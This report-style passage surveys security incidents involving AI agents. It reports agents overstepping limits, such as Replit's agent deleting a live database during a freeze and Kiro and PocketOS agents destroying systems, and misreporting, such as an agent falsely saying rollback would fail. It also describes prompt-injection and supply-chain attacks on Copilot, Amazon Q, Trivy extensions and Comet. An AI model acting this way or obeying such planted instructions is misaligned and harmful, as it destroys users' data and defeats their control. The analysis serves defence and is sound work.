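The customer's oldest control over Copilot is each employee's access permissions, because Copilot can open only what its user may open. Microsoft argues in its security documentation that these permissions also limit the damage from an injection. They do, but a finance director's permissions may cover most of what a thief would want. Many companies also share files more widely than they realise. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity points out that designers of permission systems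 relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Administrators can reduce this exposure by restricting access to SharePoint sites and limiting which sites Copilot may search.

Sensitivity labels give companies finer control. If a company labels a file or email "Confidential", for example, a DLP policy can stop Copilot from processing it. Copilot also applies the labels of its sources to the answers and files it produces. These controls limit what an attacker could steal but do not stop the attacker's text from reaching Copilot, and they work only if someone has labelled the material correctly.

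They also depend on Microsoft's software working. Microsoft has acknowledged a bug that let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the customer's data protection policies. It fixed the bug and then widened its file controls, according to Windows Report's *New DLP Update Stops Copilot From Reading Sensitive Office Files*. The change began in late March 2026, according to D365 Hub's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*. It extended the block on labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to every storage location, including employees' own computers.

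In July 2026, Microsoft introduced a control aimed at external email, the route EchoLeak used. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that a company can now stop Copilot from using any such email. The software compares the sender's domain with the company's list of its own domains and does not judge whether the message is hostile. The rule also covers messages that arrived before the company turned it on. Reddy and Gujral had argued, without testing the idea, that EchoLeak would fail if an assistant never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

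The control has a serious drawback for anyone whose work depends on customers or suppliers, because Copilot can no longer summarise messages from them. It also treats sister companies as outsiders if they have separate Microsoft 365 accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to likely targets such as executives. The control would not have stopped SearchLeak, which arrived in a link, and it does not cover an infected document that someone has already saved in OneDrive. It is off by default, and Microsoft plans to move it from preview to general availability only in late January 2027.

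Microsoft added another layer of protection against prompt injection to Defender for Office 365, its email security service. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* reports that Defender now checks messages for injections before they reach the mailbox and quarantines the messages it flags as high-confidence phishing. The feature entered preview in July 2026, with general availability planned for early September. Microsoft turned it on by default for customers with Defender's Plan 2, which comes with the more expensive business subscriptions.

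Defender's filtering restricts employees less than the outside-email rule, because Copilot can still use legitimate messages from customers. But it works only if it detects the attack, and EchoLeak's email got through because it looked like a message to a person. A cautious company could use both, filtering everyone's mail with Defender and applying the stricter rule to a few executives.

### Why a fix from Microsoft was not enough

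Microsoft's repair protected every Microsoft 365 Copilot customer at once, and no customer could have fixed the flaw alone. But Microsoft had known for about four months that the flaw could be used to steal customers' data. Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Customers also had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that nobody had exploited the flaw. A company that can keep outside email or its most sensitive files away from Copilot has some protection against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

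Buyers were worried about data exposure, although EchoLeak may not have been the main reason. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over fears that it could expose confidential data. CoreView, the company behind the survey, is a vendor with an interest in the subject. Copilot can also expose data without an attacker, for example when an employee uses it and finds an improperly shared salary file. The survey is therefore evidence of demand for control over what Copilot can read, but it cannot show how much of that demand came from prompt injection.

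As a further safeguard, Microsoft requires the user to start or approve actions that could change data or send it out. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the employee has to send it. Companies give up much of that protection when they let a coding agent run commands on live systems by itself.

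## Coding agents and the loss of live systems at SaaStr, Amazon and PocketOS

Coding agents write and change software, and many can also run commands in "production", the live systems that customers depend on. Programmers normally test changes first on a separate copy, called development or staging, where a mistake does little harm. An agent with access to production can do serious damage just by misjudging its task. This happened to SaaStr in July 2025 and to PocketOS in April 2026. According to the Financial Times, it also happened at Amazon in December 2025, although Amazon gives a different explanation.

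### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service that hosts apps and supplies an AI agent to write them. According to a press article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days directing the agent to build a front end, the part of an app that people see and use, for a database of business contacts. The agent could change the live database as well as the code, because Replit did not yet automatically keep a separate database for development.

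Lemkin then declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing. He had also told it to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that rollback, Replit's function for returning a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described rollback as covering database changes. The error could have made the loss permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that knowing more about AI's false statements would not have prevented the deletion but would have led him to challenge the agent's account of it.

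When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after some database queries came back empty. Newspapers quoted this widely, but it is poor evidence of the cause. A model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible account from the conversation so far, which includes the user's accusation. It may be right about which commands ran, since their output is in the conversation, but it has no record of why it chose them.

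Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and improved its rollback function. It also started work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", but this is true only if the agent working on the development database has no other way to reach the production database.

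### Amazon's outage and its two explanations

Amazon offers a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm. Four sources told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers used, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings on which the service ran. Rebuilding an environment can be a sensible way to repair a test system, but on a live system it leaves customers without the service until the new copy works.

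According to the newspaper's account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires for such changes. A senior employee told the newspaper there had been at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved another Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer.

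Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting. According to Amazon, the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and no customer enquired about it. In its published statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

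Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The newspaper's account and this narrower denial could both be true if the newspaper's sources were describing an internal system.

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. These measures are consistent with the claim of user error, since a company that blamed a badly set permission would also tighten its permissions, though The Decoder thinks they fit that claim poorly. The Stack makes the better objection that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access, an agent that inherits it could still delete an environment without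 anyone reviewing that decision.

A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site. A briefing note for a March 2026 engineering meeting, excerpted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), described a "trend of incidents". It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that incident an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times also reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.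 Amazon denies introducing such a requirement. The note suggests that some people inside Amazon saw AI tools as a risk to reliability, but it does not establish what Kiro did in December.

### PocketOS and a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Unlike SaaStr, it had separated staging from production, but an agent working in staging still deleted its production data. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The day after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

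During a routine task, the agent came across credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, which serves as a program's password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026, although the entry in a public register of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April. Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday" in a post that 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* dates to Saturday. Crane also described 23 April as the day before the incident.

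Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the widest access Railway grants. Crane complained that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did have tokens limited to one project or one environment, but that its process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

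On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping his customers rebuild newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers were operating again with gaps in their records.

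Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, so the early reports of a permanent three-month loss are out of date. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own. Deleting the volume through the API also triggered a deletion of its backups, which made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane had good reason to believe they were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

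Railway already allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through the API had no such protection. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of backups. This control works regardless of why the agent made the request or whether the model correctly identified what the volume contained, as long as a person notices the mistake in time. PocketOS noticed within ten minutes.

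Delayed deletion prevents only some losses, though. If the agent had logged in to the database and emptied its tables, as an ordinary database user can, Railway's delay would not have applied because the volume would still have existed. A delay also cannot reverse the theft of data or a payment to the wrong account.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a control

Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane had written safety rules into his project's settings. Such instructions can at best make the model more likely to act appropriately. As Crane says, system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The software that carries out the model's requests does not check them against the instructions, so a deletion goes ahead if the model requests it and the agent's credentials allow it.

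Crane emphasizes what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. The rule the agent quoted also had a gap, because it prohibited only destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway does not involve git. Most human programmers would have understood that the rule was meant to protect the company's work in general, but code that blocked deletions would not have depended on the agent understanding this.

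An instruction can also disappear while the agent is working. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, and some employers have banned it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task produces more text than fits, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction, as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* also explains. The model then continued with the job of clearing the inbox without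 the condition she had set.

Yue had tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox, where it worked well. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the trial could not have revealed the problem. She sent several messages from her phone over about three minutes telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

According to Tom's Hardware, an instruction saved in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. The model may still act against that instruction, as the agents at SaaStr and PocketOS did with theirs. If OpenClaw had only had permission to read the mailbox, it could not have deleted any email, even after losing every instruction Yue gave.

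A product's safety mode works only if its code enforces the limits correctly. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan, and a member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

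Several AI companies made a related mistake in security tests in 2026, when their models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered this more an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and revised that judgement, finding that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Meta said in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm running the tests, had given one of its models internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks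 another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three incidents from May, and its security executive Heather Adkins said that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped" (TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had fixed all the known problems on its side. Testers had instructed the models to break into a target, and Anthropic ran its models without the usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary business agent causes harm. They do show that testers need to disconnect a model from the internet, because telling it that it has no access does not prevent it from using an open connection.

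### Whether "user error" explains the losses

In explaining the Kiro outage, Amazon blamed the configuration rather than the AI, as Anthropic did in its first account of its tests. Such explanations are often true but incomplete. Each of these losses had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it, so a company can truthfully point to a cause that lies with someone else. A more useful question is which single change would have prevented the loss whatever the model did, and who could have made it.

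At SaaStr, a separate live database that the agent could not reach would have prevented the loss, and Replit could have provided one by default. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, and the product let him give that instruction but did not enforce it. "User error" is therefore a poor description of this case, even though Lemkin may have been unwise to keep valuable data in an experimental project. Masad did not blame him.

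The term fits Yue's case better, because she chose to give an agent power over her real inbox when it needed only to read the messages and make suggestions. Still, her mistake was to trust an instruction that had worked before, and if someone who works on AI alignment can make that mistake, most office workers probably can too.

At Amazon, a narrower role or a second person's approval of the deletion would probably have prevented the outage, so the company is right that access control was a cause. That does not make the involvement of AI "a coincidence", as Amazon put it. The role allowed the deletion, but if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro decided to carry it out, and an engineer with the same permissions might have repaired the system instead. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements about the outage contain no figures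 comparing mistakes with and without them.

Calling the outage "user error" also obscures who was responsible, because the user was an Amazon engineer using Amazon's agent with permissions that Amazon had set. The label protects the reputation of a product that Amazon offers to other companies, but the fault still lies within Amazon.

The PocketOS case is the most complicated, because three companies and a model each contributed. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says he was using Anthropic's "flagship" model and had given it explicit safety rules. He does not mention whether he had let Cursor run commands without his approval. Requiring approval might have stopped the deletion, but a busy programmer could also have approved it, since the request contained only a long identifier and nothing to show that the volume was in production.

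Railway and Crane both recommend narrower tokens. Limiting the token to staging would have protected the production volume, but the token might then have been useless for managing the live service's domains. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but he mentions no way to limit them to certain actions, such as changing domains, so a project token for production might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane also asks for tokens limited by type of operation, which would have allowed domain changes without allowing the volume to be deleted.

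Railway's delay on deletions is the change most likely to have saved PocketOS's data by itself. It would have worked even with an unreliable model, a token with excessive permissions and no human approval, but only Railway could have introduced it. Crane could have reduced the damage by keeping a recent copy of the database with another provider, which would have cut the gap in his records from three months to perhaps a day.

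Crane could also have kept the token somewhere safer. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. The token was in a file on a developer's machine, where an agent could find it without an attacker's help and malicious software with the same access could have found it just as easily.

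## Attacks through developers' AI tools, from Amazon Q to LiteLLM

Developers' computers often hold credentials like the token the PocketOS agent found, and coding agents give attackers new ways to reach them. These agents read text written by strangers, including comments in code, bug reports on public projects and the documentation of packages (ready-made code that programmers download). They can also run commands using the developer's credentials. A typical coding agent therefore has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and can also delete things.

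An attacker can use prompt injection, for example by writing instructions into a bug report that the agent will read. They can also tamper with software that the developer installs, which is called a supply-chain attack. In an ordinary supply-chain attack, the malicious code runs like any other program, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a model, and a filter for hostile prompts won't stop it. Some attacks on AI tools combine the two methods.

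Coding agents made up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked for its 2026 report, according to Help Net Security. The projects with the most security advisories, in which a vendor describes a flaw and its fix, were n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). Of these five, only Claude Code and Roo-Code are mainly coding agents, and n8n is a platform for automating office workflows, although Help Net Security takes the counts as a sign that coding agents are the centre of the problem.

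### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into version 1.84.0 of the extension that adds Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, to the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to an access token in the extension's build system that had broader GitHub permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public code on GitHub, and the release process automatically included the addition in the published version.

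The added code would have started Amazon Q's command-line agent and given it a prompt. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which draws on a report by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, describes the prompt as an instruction to delete files, terminate AWS servers and remove cloud data. The prompt never reached the agent because the attacker's code contained a syntax error. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of flaws, calls the code "inert" and rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10.

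The attack might have worked if the code's syntax had been correct. The code ran whenever the extension started, so the agent would have received the prompt, and the damage would have depended on whether the model followed it and what its credentials allowed. The release process had let the code through, and customers escaped harm because of the attacker's syntax error.

AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. The Center for Internet Security classes the case as prompt injection, which fairly describes what the attacker wanted the agent to do. But the attacker got in through the supply chain, and a token with fewer permissions would have kept the code out regardless of how the model responded to the prompt.

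### A connector that changed after approval

Companies use a service called Postmark to send email. In 2025, an attacker copied Postmark's postmark-mcp project and published the copy under the same name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server, a program that connects an AI assistant to an outside service. The security company Koi found that the first fifteen versions worked properly. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the next version to 17 September. That version added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker's server.

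This was an ordinary supply-chain attack. The model called the tool to send an email, and the tool added a recipient that the model had not specified.

A developer who checked and approved the fifteenth version made a sound decision about that version. But people usually approve a tool by name, and the software may later fetch a newer version under the same name. The new code then has all the access granted to the old code. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) had warned in April of a related trick that some researchers call a "rug pull". The tool's operator waits for the user's approval and then adds hostile instructions to the tool's description. This is prompt injection, because the model reads the description.

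Software can catch a changed tool description by comparing it with the approved one. That check would have missed an extra line in postmark-mcp's code, so a company would have had to review each new version before installing it. If the tool runs on its operator's servers, the customer cannot review the code and can only limit what data the tool receives.

Koi estimated that the change affected 300 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* explains this figure as 20% of 15,000 users, but that would be 3,000. The 15,000 is probably a slip for 1,500, which would give 300 and is close to the 1,643 downloads that ThaiCERT reports. The 20% is also a guess about how many people were actively using the package. Removing the package from npm did not remove the copies already installed.

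Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman complained that such connectors "don't appear in any asset inventory" and skip the checks companies make on suppliers, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. An employer cannot tell its staff to remove a connector it doesn't know they have.

### The malicious versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a code library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Dozens of agent frameworks depend on it, including CrewAI and Microsoft GraphRAG, so developers may have it without having chosen it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the added code as a credential stealer that looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server.

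In one of the versions, the malware ran whenever Python started, even during installation. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that a bug made the malware launch copies of itself without limit, which exposed the attack. A FutureSearch engineer's copy of Cursor had started a connector that depended on LiteLLM, downloading the bad version six minutes after its upload. FutureSearch says the laptop froze and the engineer used Claude Code to find out why.

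Reports disagree about the scale of the attack. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours, but the number appears to come from FutureSearch, which counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. LiteLLM also says the versions were live for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figures deserve the most weight, although it does not explain the difference. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, because a company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

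### What the bot did and what people did

The affected companies' advisories do not support Help Net Security's account of the attacks. Help Net Security attributes the whole chain to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot that supposedly needed no human direction after its launch, and reports that anyone who updated LiteLLM during the attack installed the bot.

The bot was real. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a warning sent through the Open Source Security Foundation's mailing list, called its attacks an autonomous campaign. The bot exploited GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs a project's tests and other routine jobs, sometimes when a stranger proposes a change. Some projects had set up these jobs so that the stranger's code ran with access to the project's secrets. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports attacks on at least seven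 projects between 21 February and 2 March, including projects at Microsoft and Datadog. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, and his article says in one place that the bot ran code in "at least 4" projects and in another that it did so in "at least 6".

The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used OpenClaw to find and attack targets. Neither the self-description nor the report shows how often a person chose a target or corrected the agent.

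In one attack, the bot tried prompt injection on ambient-code, a project that used Claude to review proposed changes. It replaced the file containing Claude's instructions for the project with text telling Claude to alter another file and post a fake approval. Claude refused and posted a warning, and did the same when the bot tried a subtler version. Sharma points out that Claude had no permission to change files, so that part of the attack would have failed anyway. But Claude did have permission to post comments, so only its refusal prevented the fake approval.

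The attack that led to LiteLLM began at Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Sharma says the bot stole a powerful access token from the project. But BoostSecurity found that another account had attacked Trivy about five hours before what it regards as the start of the bot's campaign, and had probably taken the token then. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* reproduces a timeline from Trivy's lead maintainer, which shows that someone had used the token by noon on 27 February, about fifteen hours before the bot's own attempt on Trivy. The maintainer thinks the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. If so, the bot may have been one tool of a person who also worked by hand.

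Whoever held the token also published malicious versions of Trivy's editor extension. These tried to start five AI agents, including Claude and Codex, on the developer's computer in their least restricted modes, with instructions to collect credentials and create a public repository for the stolen data. As with Amazon Q, a supply-chain attack delivered a hostile prompt. Robert reports that the versions were available for about 34 hours, but that nobody had found a repository matching those instructions.

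Aqua replaced its credentials after the February attack but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March, attackers who still had access published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub Action, which runs Trivy in automated jobs, to malicious code. The malware stole credentials and let the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected.

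LiteLLM was one of those users. Its automated build system ran Trivy as a security check without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives two other causes: all the build steps shared one environment, and the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored there. The malicious scanner could therefore read passwords that a security scan did not need, and the attackers probably used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

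The evidence suggests that people carried out these March attacks. The malware in Trivy contained the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua warns that this could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that members coordinated openly on Telegram before and after the LiteLLM attack, and that the attackers left similar taunts at both companies. Neither Aqua's advisory nor LiteLLM's mentions hackerbot-claw.

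According to the best-supported account, a largely automated campaign attacked several projects in February, and people used stolen credentials to poison Trivy and then LiteLLM in March. It is not known whether those people also ran the February campaign. The malicious LiteLLM release was an ordinary supply-chain attack that did not require a model to follow a hostile instruction. Three days later, the March campaign reached telnyx, a library for telephone services, according to Datadog Security Labs. The attackers seem to have targeted whatever software their stolen credentials gave them access to, whether or not it involved AI.

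### Approved commands and sandboxes that failed

Prompt injection matters more in a group of flaws in the coding agents themselves. To avoid asking permission hundreds of times a day, many agents have an allowlist, a list of commands they may run without approval. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor that let some basic commands run even though they were not on its allowlist. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these commands and change settings that approved commands relied on. The agent would then run an approved command with an effect the attacker had chosen.

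The allowlist checked the names of commands but not the settings that determined what they did. Help Net Security argues that the allowlist made the attack easier by automatically approving the commands the attacker needed. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, and the January 2026 record gives the flaw a critical score of 9.2.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges a related problem in the two agents, which could run commands such as "find" without asking. This could expose a user to instructions hidden in a malicious file, because "find" searches for files but can also start other programs.

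A sandbox is a stricter safeguard that confines an agent to certain files and network connections, whatever commands it runs. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, had a flaw with a 2025 record number that let the agent's own output redefine the sandbox's boundary, according to Help Net Security. An attacker who controlled that output could therefore move the boundary.

AWS disclosed another Amazon Q flaw in June 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that a malicious project could contain settings that made the software run commands when a developer opened the project and marked it as trusted. The flaw resembles prompt injection but is a different kind of vulnerability, because the software ran the commands directly, without any decision by a model.

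These flaws are all faults in particular deterministic controls, and engineers could fix them with ordinary patches. A company that gave up its allowlists and sandboxes because of them would have to rely on the model to recognise every attack.

### Pinned versions and short-lived credentials

Many developers' setups installed the newest version of LiteLLM automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest release. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, was unaffected because it specified exact versions, a practice called pinning.

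To be effective, pinning has to identify the code itself. The attackers who compromised Trivy moved existing version labels to malicious code, so users who had pinned a label received it anyway. Pinning to a hash, a fingerprint computed from the code, avoids this because any change to the code produces a different hash. But a hash does not prove that the code was safe to begin with. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) describes how the attackers added a hash to Trivy's release process that looked like good security practice but pointed to a malicious component they had made.

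PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", in which a company's software ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within hours. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to scan for vulnerabilities and make exceptions for urgent updates. The approach depends on someone else finding the malware during the wait.

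Another weakness was that LiteLLM's stolen passwords worked until someone cancelled them. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system instead gives a project's build process a temporary credential for each release. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. It would probably have stopped the attackers from uploading files with a stolen password, but it does not help if they control the release process, as they did at Trivy.

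LiteLLM has since pinned its GitHub Actions, begun to separate security scans from publishing, and moved towards temporary credentials. It also plans a cooldown for its own dependencies. Both LiteLLM and telnyx have adopted Trusted Publishers.

Suppliers made these changes, although one of them, LiteLLM, was also a Trivy user. The number of corporate buyers that have made similar changes is unknown. In April 2025, Microsoft advised companies to allow only approved packages and applications, which would include connectors, but this is weak evidence that companies did so. An approved list would also need to record the exact version of each connector, because a list of names alone would have allowed the malicious version of postmark-mcp.

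### The complaint about advisories

A company that pins its software to specific versions no longer receives fixes automatically, so it needs vendors to announce which versions are dangerous. Critics complain that vendors fix flaws in AI tools without publishing advisories.

The Amazon Q incident gives this complaint some support. AWS first acknowledged it on 23 July 2025. The attacker had contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". BeyondMachines calls AWS's initial response opaque. The first version of the AWS bulletin said that someone had "attempted" to change the code and that no users were affected. The 25 July update acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. A customer who read only the first version might have seen no reason to check for malicious code.

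The timing of the disclosure is easier to defend for the 2026 Amazon Q flaw. SC Media reports that AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a patch on 12 May, but the bulletin followed only on 23 June. The delay gave customers time to update before attackers learned the details, and AWS said the affected component updates automatically for most users. But a company that had turned off automatic updates could have run the old version for six weeks after the fix without knowing it was vulnerable.

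Aqua published its first advisories quickly, but Robert complains that useful detail did not come until thirteen days after the March attack. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because Aqua was still investigating and the attackers regained access on 22 March.

The vendor eventually published an advisory in all these cases, so they are better evidence of late or vague notices than of silent fixes. Silent fixes would leave little public trace, and nobody knows how many there are. Advisory counts are therefore a poor way to compare products. Claude Code's 22 advisories may reflect many flaws or a greater willingness to publish them, and a buyer who counts them against the product gives its vendor a reason to publish fewer.

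## AI browsers and OpenClaw, and employers' decisions to block them

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click, type and move between sites for the user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both released in 2025, gave office workers agents with the kind of broad access that mostly programmers' tools had before. OpenClaw, the personal agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, spread in early 2026 and could operate the user's whole computer. Many employers blocked these products before suffering any losses from them.

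### What the agent gains from a logged-in browser

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies them on later requests. This is why a person who logged in to Gmail on Monday may still be logged in on Friday. A malicious page in another tab normally can't read that person's email, because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading another site's data.

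That policy does not stop a user from reading an email in one tab and copying it into another. An AI browser's agent can do the same using the user's sessions. If the agent follows instructions on a web page, whoever wrote them can use it to act on any site where the user is logged in. Such a browser has all three parts of the lethal trifecta almost by default, since the agent can send data out through any comment box.

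Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated the problem in Comet. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet gave its model part of the web page without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user clicked a button to summarise a Reddit discussion that included a comment with hidden instructions. The agent looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. The attack required no further action from the user and no access to the site beyond the ability to post a comment.

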